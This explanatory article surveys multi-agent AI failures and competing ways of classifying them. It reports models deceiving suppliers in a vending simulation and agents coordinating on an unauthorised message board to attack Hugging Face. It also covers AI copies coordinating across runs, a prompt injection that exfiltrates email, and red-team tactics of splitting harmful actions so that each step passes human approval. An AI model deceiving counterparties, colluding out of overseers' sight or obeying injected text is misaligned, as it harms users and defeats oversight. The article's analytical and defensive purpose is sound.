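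In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, but since all three cheated, that result doesn't show whether cheating helped it win.

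Models may behave differently when real people could lose money. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 often recognized that it was in a simulation, and that its refusals to collude seemed to be based on the risk of punishment rather than on ethics. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model distinguished real records of its use from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time. With real suppliers, an agent that cheats because it thinks nobody is real might be more honest, while one that behaves well because it expects a penalty might be less honest.

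### What a group does to its members

The largest known case of agents influencing one another happened by accident during OpenAI tests in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The question here is whether the group gave those agents a new aim or only helped them pursue one they already had.

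Anderson offers evidence for both views. At least one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it", and there is no sign so far that any agent tried to stop or report the others. OpenAI believes that training the models to work as subagents, which take their tasks from another agent in charge, contributed by making them more willing to defer to other agents in general. Such an agent might treat a message from a peer as an assignment.

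However, the agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck on their own tasks. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Once there, it could copy methods that others had shared, including some it might not have found alone. On this view, the board made agents that were already misbehaving more effective at it.

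The agents' motive also suggests that their aims didn't change much. Anderson says they were trying to get the answers to their own test. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is similar to how the Norwegian traders probed Timber Hill's pricing rule. On either account, the agents were still interested in their own metric. Papadopoulos and colleagues' infected agents, by contrast, took up an ideology that had nothing to do with their work.

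A group can change what an agent is willing to do to achieve its aim without changing the aim itself. An agent that wants a high score may hold back from attacking until it sees that hundreds of others have attacked. The remark about peers fits this explanation better than it fits a change of aim. But it is a single quoted remark, and the agent could have added it as an excuse after deciding to attack.

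The 700 out of 1,200 figure can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many would have joined without the board. An experiment could separate the possibilities by giving one group of agents the shared methods with no hint that anyone had used them, telling a second group only that their peers were attacking, and telling a third group nothing. If the second group attacked more often than the third, their peers' example alone would be having an effect.

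OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests, so agents in ordinary use might be harder to recruit. But Anderson reports similar behavior in Anthropic's models. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs and shared accounts that other copies had created. He considers that case less serious, and he doesn't know whether Anthropic trains its models as subagents in the way OpenAI does. If it doesn't, deference learned from that training can't be the whole explanation.

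## 2025-2026: newer classifications, tested on the same cases

Manheim's five modes include input spoofing, which describes the Rust agent's false health check, but none of them describes the vending-machine cartels. He defined a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent harms its own outcome, whereas agents that fix prices profit at their customers' expense. Since 2025, several groups have proposed other classifications of what goes wrong between agents, and at least one covers cartels.

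### Sorting by what the agents want

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures first by whether cooperation between the agents is wanted. When it is unwanted, as between sellers in a market, the failure is collusion. When it is wanted, the failure is miscoordination if the agents have the same objective and conflict if their objectives partly differ.

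To produce miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Under Hammond and colleagues' distinction, Manheim's overfishing villages, which can't see the total catch, are miscoordinating, while villages that knowingly overfish at the others' expense are in conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' objectives themselves.

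They also name seven risk factors behind such failures. Agents may hold private information (information asymmetries), small changes may spread through a network of agents (network effects), and agents may adapt to one another in runaway loops (destabilising dynamics). Competition and training may favour bad behaviour (selection pressures), and agents may be unable to make credible promises (commitment and trust). A group may acquire goals or abilities that no member has (emergent agency), and having many agents creates new openings for attackers (multi-agent security). They consider Manheim's 2019 paper the closest to their own, but think its focus on over-optimisation can't neatly capture all of these factors.

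Their definition of conflict covers exploitation that wastes value but leaves out exploitation that only transfers it from victim to exploiter. An outcome counts as conflict if it isn't on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make one agent better off and no agent worse off. Suppose a seller gets a shopping agent to pay $10 too much for a kettle. The seller gains exactly what the buyer loses, so no other split of the money would make one better off without making the other worse off, and the definition doesn't count this as conflict. JPMorgan's spoofing does count if its victims really lost $1.80 for every dollar the bank made, because they could have paid the bank $1.20 for each of those dollars not to do it, and both sides would have been better off.

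### Sorting by where the attack gets in

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, released a list to help security teams understand what an attacker could do to their systems (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). After a year of attacking deployed systems, the team revised the list and added seven categories (*Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, 2026).

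Goal hijacking is one of them. The original list covered taking over an agent, but didn't clearly separate how an agent is taken over from the aim of changing its goal. In goal hijacking, instructions that look like part of the job redirect the agent but leave it otherwise intact. One example is the shopping agent that stopped trying to save its user money and bought the $49.99 shirt.

The red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. It wore approvers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The approver resembles the victim in Manheim's adversarial optimisation. Her goal is a safe outcome, but her metric is whether each step looks safe, and the attacker chooses steps that pass.

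OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, listed the ten main risks to agentic applications with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. "Agent goal hijack" is first on the list. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, gives an example in *Agentic Security* in which a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread. One message contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant sends them to the attacker. Sotiropoulos also describes the entries for poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.

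The boundaries between the entries aren't settled. *OWASP ASI01*, a guide to goal hijacking from the software company Galileo, describes rogue agents as drifting from their purpose without an attacker. But Sotiropoulos includes repeated injections among the causes of rogue agents, so an agent that an attacker gradually redirected with dozens of messages would fit both entries.

Chu's more basic objection is that an attack's type doesn't tell a designer where to put the defence. In one of Chu's examples, a tampered email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider. In another, a project file let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot. An older OWASP list puts both under insecure plugins, but checking a tool's origin before installing it would help only with the email tool. The Copilot attack calls for isolating what tools return.

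Chu therefore divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the components it installs, and governance. Two kinds of attack belong to different layers only if neither layer's defences stop attacks on the other and a defender monitoring one layer needs extra instruments to see attacks on the other. A separate scale records the time between an attack entering the system and doing harm. For example, a false preference saved today and used next month is an attack on memory that crosses sessions, so a monitor that examines one session at a time will never detect both the saving and the use.

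Chu also proves that a defence that reads only one layer can't detect an attack that appears only in another, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Whether real attacks appear in only one layer is an empirical question, and Chu describes several that appear in more than one.

### Supervisors and their sub-agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, take up a position that Manheim's critics held in 2018. They consider a supervisor agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their answers. Each sub-agent has read things that the supervisor hasn't, and the supervisor usually can't see the sub-agent's reasoning. If their goals also differ, economists would expect two problems: hidden information, where a sub-agent misrepresents itself before it gets the job, and hidden action, where it does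 something else once it has the job.

Economists deal with such problems through mechanism design, which means choosing the rules so that self-interested agents do what the designer wants. In Rauba and colleagues' example, an employer can't see whether a gold miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the employer pays him the minimum, which is zero in the example. If the employer instead pays a $100 bonus for a good find, the expected profits are

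fixed wage: 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000

bonus: 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ $1,433

Hard work earns the miner an extra 100/3 ≈ $33 on average, so the bonus works if the effort costs him less than that.

The example only works if the employer can recognise gold. If the miner could fake a good find more easily than he could dig for one, the employer would end up paying for fakes, which is a cobra effect. Bonuses are therefore safest where the metric is already close to the goal. Rauba and colleagues also recommend better screening to tell superficially aligned agents from robustly aligned ones, but a screening test is another metric that an agent may learn to pass.

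Their argument also depends on sub-agents having goals of their own. The evidence they cite comes largely from simulations, including some in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. In Anthropic's three-language experiment, the agents' orders were enough to make them fight one another, even without such goals.

### Training in a world that doesn't answer back

Faulty training is the culprit in Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an action a in state s leads to a new state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). Once developers release an agent with policy π, people, institutions and other programs respond to it, so it faces

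P_π(s′ | s, a)

which depends on the policy. An agent that did well against the fixed P may do badly against P_π. Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation of this kind "self-undermining", because the harder an agent exploits a regularity in past data, the more reason it gives others to change their behaviour.

This is close to Goodhart's point about monetary targets and to Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which faking an attribute is more rewarding when a rule gives it more weight.

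Trivedi and colleagues stress that none of the agents has to be misaligned. They imagine booking agents that make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables even though every agent did what its owner asked. Trivedi and colleagues give the same explanation for the Flash Crash and for the high prices that pricing algorithms can learn to charge.

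The argument works well for shopping agents, whose developers can't know in advance how sellers will rewrite their listings. It works less well for KataGo, which trained by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, yet KataGo still lost to a trick that amateurs can handle. Training against an opponent that adapts is therefore not enough to protect an agent from an attack the opponent never tries.

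Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents against other agents that adapt, and to design institutions as well as agents. Changing the institution can be easier than changing the agents, for example by having a marketplace hold all offers until a deadline.

### Starting from the logs

Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), built their classification from records of language-model teams at work. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators in that study examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42% of failures came from how the task or roles were specified, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from poor checking of results.

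The collection has since grown to 1,642 runs, and a language model supplied the labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that this model's labels matched those of experts with 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the observed agreement was 94%, a kappa of 0.77 implies a chance agreement of about 74%. That would make sense if most of the 14 failures are absent from most runs, since two annotators who usually answer "absent" will usually agree by chance. The labels are still fairly good, but not as good as 94% agreement suggests.

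*EAIR* (2026) used its own auditing agent to examine 100 of the runs rather than treating those labels as the truth. The auditor reported a problem in 29. In a recurring pattern, an agent was unsure of something or had made a mistake but handed over its work without expressing any doubt, and the next agent treated the claim as established. Manheim's list gave no way to predict whether an error would grow or fade along a chain of agents. In these runs, each handover could make an error look more certain even if the error itself didn't grow.

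*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models wouldn't be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. Anthropic's backend experiment supports this in one respect. Mythos 5 agents made peace far more often than older models, but they couldn't reconcile three contradictory orders.

### Six cases, four schemes

The table uses OWASP's agentic list as the security scheme. Most placements are matters of judgement, and "none" means that no category fits the case without being stretched.

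| Case | Manheim's five modes | Incentives and risk factors | OWASP's agentic list | Principal-agent view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum ignition | Adversarial optimisation if the trades are real, input spoofing if the orders are false | Conflict, through information asymmetries | None | None, because the trader doesn't work for his victims |
| Poisoned reward | Goal co-option | Multi-agent security, but out of scope if only one AI system is involved | None | None for an outsider, hidden action if the attacker runs the training for the owner |
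| Injected instruction | Input spoofing, or goal co-option if the page counts as something the agent relies on | Multi-agent security, with the same limit on scope | Goal hijack, and also poisoned memory if the agent saves the text | None, because the agent has no conflicting goal until it reads the text |
| Listing tuned to a shopping agent | Adversarial optimisation, or input spoofing if the claims are false | Information asymmetries, and conflict if the result is wasteful | None if the claims are true, poisoned context if they are false | Hidden information, although the seller isn't a sub-agent |
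| False health check | Input spoofing | Conflict, through information asymmetries | Insecure communication or rogue agents | Hidden action, although the agent deceives a colleague and not its supervisor |
| Two pricing bots | Accidental steering | Destabilising dynamics, and by definition also conflict | Cascading failures, at a stretch | None, because both bots obeyed their owners |

OWASP's agentic list has no entry for cases involving real trades or truthful listings, since nobody breaks in, lies or gives the victim an instruction. A security team could check all ten entries and find no fault with Timber Hill's pricing rule. The list also leaves out rewards poisoned during training, which fit better in OWASP's separate list for language models, under its entry on poisoned training data. Sotiropoulos points out that developers now often adapt agents through memory instead of retraining.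 For those agents, poisoned memory, which the agentic list does cover, can have many of the same effects as a poisoned reward.

The pricing bots can be classified in two ways under Hammond and colleagues' scheme. The outcome counts as conflict by definition, because nobody will pay $23.7 million for a book about flies and both sellers would do better with sensible prices. But Hammond and colleagues assign the Flash Crash, a similar runaway process, only to network effects and destabilising dynamics, with no failure mode. The bots are more like the Flash Crash than like rivals in a dispute, so classifying them the same way seems better than calling the outcome conflict.

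The principal-agent view doesn't naturally cover four of the cases, at least when the attacker is an outsider. The title of Rauba and colleagues' paper therefore claims too much, although their argument is mostly about supervisors and sub-agents, where the view fits. The economics behind the view also helps with the product listing. Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden information with a used-car seller who knows the car's defects. A warranty helps there because it is expensive for someone selling a bad car, and a kettle seller could offer one too.

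For the false health check, the schemes suggest different repairs. Manheim's label focuses on the watchdog's metric, so the watchdog's owner should make it examine the running program instead of a status message. Microsoft's revised list has a category for agents that make false claims about their identity, and recommends proving identity cryptographically. That would help only if the Rust agent couldn't steal the key, which is uncertain because some of the agents had administrator rights. Hammond and colleagues' scheme focuses on the clash of objectives, which a truce might settle. Under the principal-agent view, whoever gave the orders could withdraw two of them, the only one of these repairs that would remove the reason for the attack.

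Trivedi and colleagues diagnose a problem with training more than they classify cases. Their diagnosis fits the Timber Hill and Amazon cases, where the designers and sellers assumed that other traders wouldn't respond to their rules. It fits injected instructions less well, because the agent's mistake is about whose words to obey, and it could make that mistake even if its environment never changed.

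### Does it matter if the categories overlap?

Manheim hoped in 2018 that his categories wouldn't overlap, but several of the cases fit two of them. His best defence is that each of these cases is really two attacks with one name. For example, the two kinds of momentum ignition call for different precautions. That defence doesn't work for the injected instruction, because its category depends only on what "relies on" means.

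Hammond and colleagues say that their risk factors may overlap and may not be complete, which is reasonable because a failure can have several causes. The line between two of their three failure modes, miscoordination and conflict, is less strict than it looks, because it depends on how much the agents' objectives differ. For example, they treat two self-driving cars on the same road as sharing an objective because a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by getting ahead.

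Microsoft can accept some overlap between headings because it describes its list as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". A team that considers the same attack under two headings loses a little time, but a team that considers it under neither may miss it. Chu can't defend overlap this way, having criticised other lists for sending defenders to the wrong place. A better answer is that Chu's layers are separate even when an attack passes through several, and the designer then needs a defence at each. The survey's 116 papers took up 144 places in Chu's grid of layers and times, so a fair number belonged in more than one.

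In Rauba and colleagues' classification, hidden information is a problem before the supervisor delegates, and hidden action is a problem after. A sub-agent that conceals its aims to get a job and then pursues them causes both problems. The supervisor would then need both screening and monitoring.

Overlapping categories cause more trouble when people use a classification for counting. *LumiMAS* (2025) matches indirect prompt injection to at least five of Cemri and colleagues' 14 failures, including ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Those are symptoms, and one attack can produce all of them. *Ask Your Advisor* handles this by giving each failed run one main label and listing the rest separately. When people checked 40 runs, they chose the same main label as the automatic method in 35. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead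 allows several labels per failure, because the causes interact.

Both solutions are sensible, but they would produce different statistics from the same logs. Suppose ten runs fail, and in each an unclear task leads one agent to ignore another. If the main label goes to the earliest cause, all ten failures are specification problems, but if each failure can have several labels, half the labels are for misalignment between agents. The owner couldn't learn from either figure how many failures a clearer task description would prevent. She would have to rewrite the description and run the tasks again.
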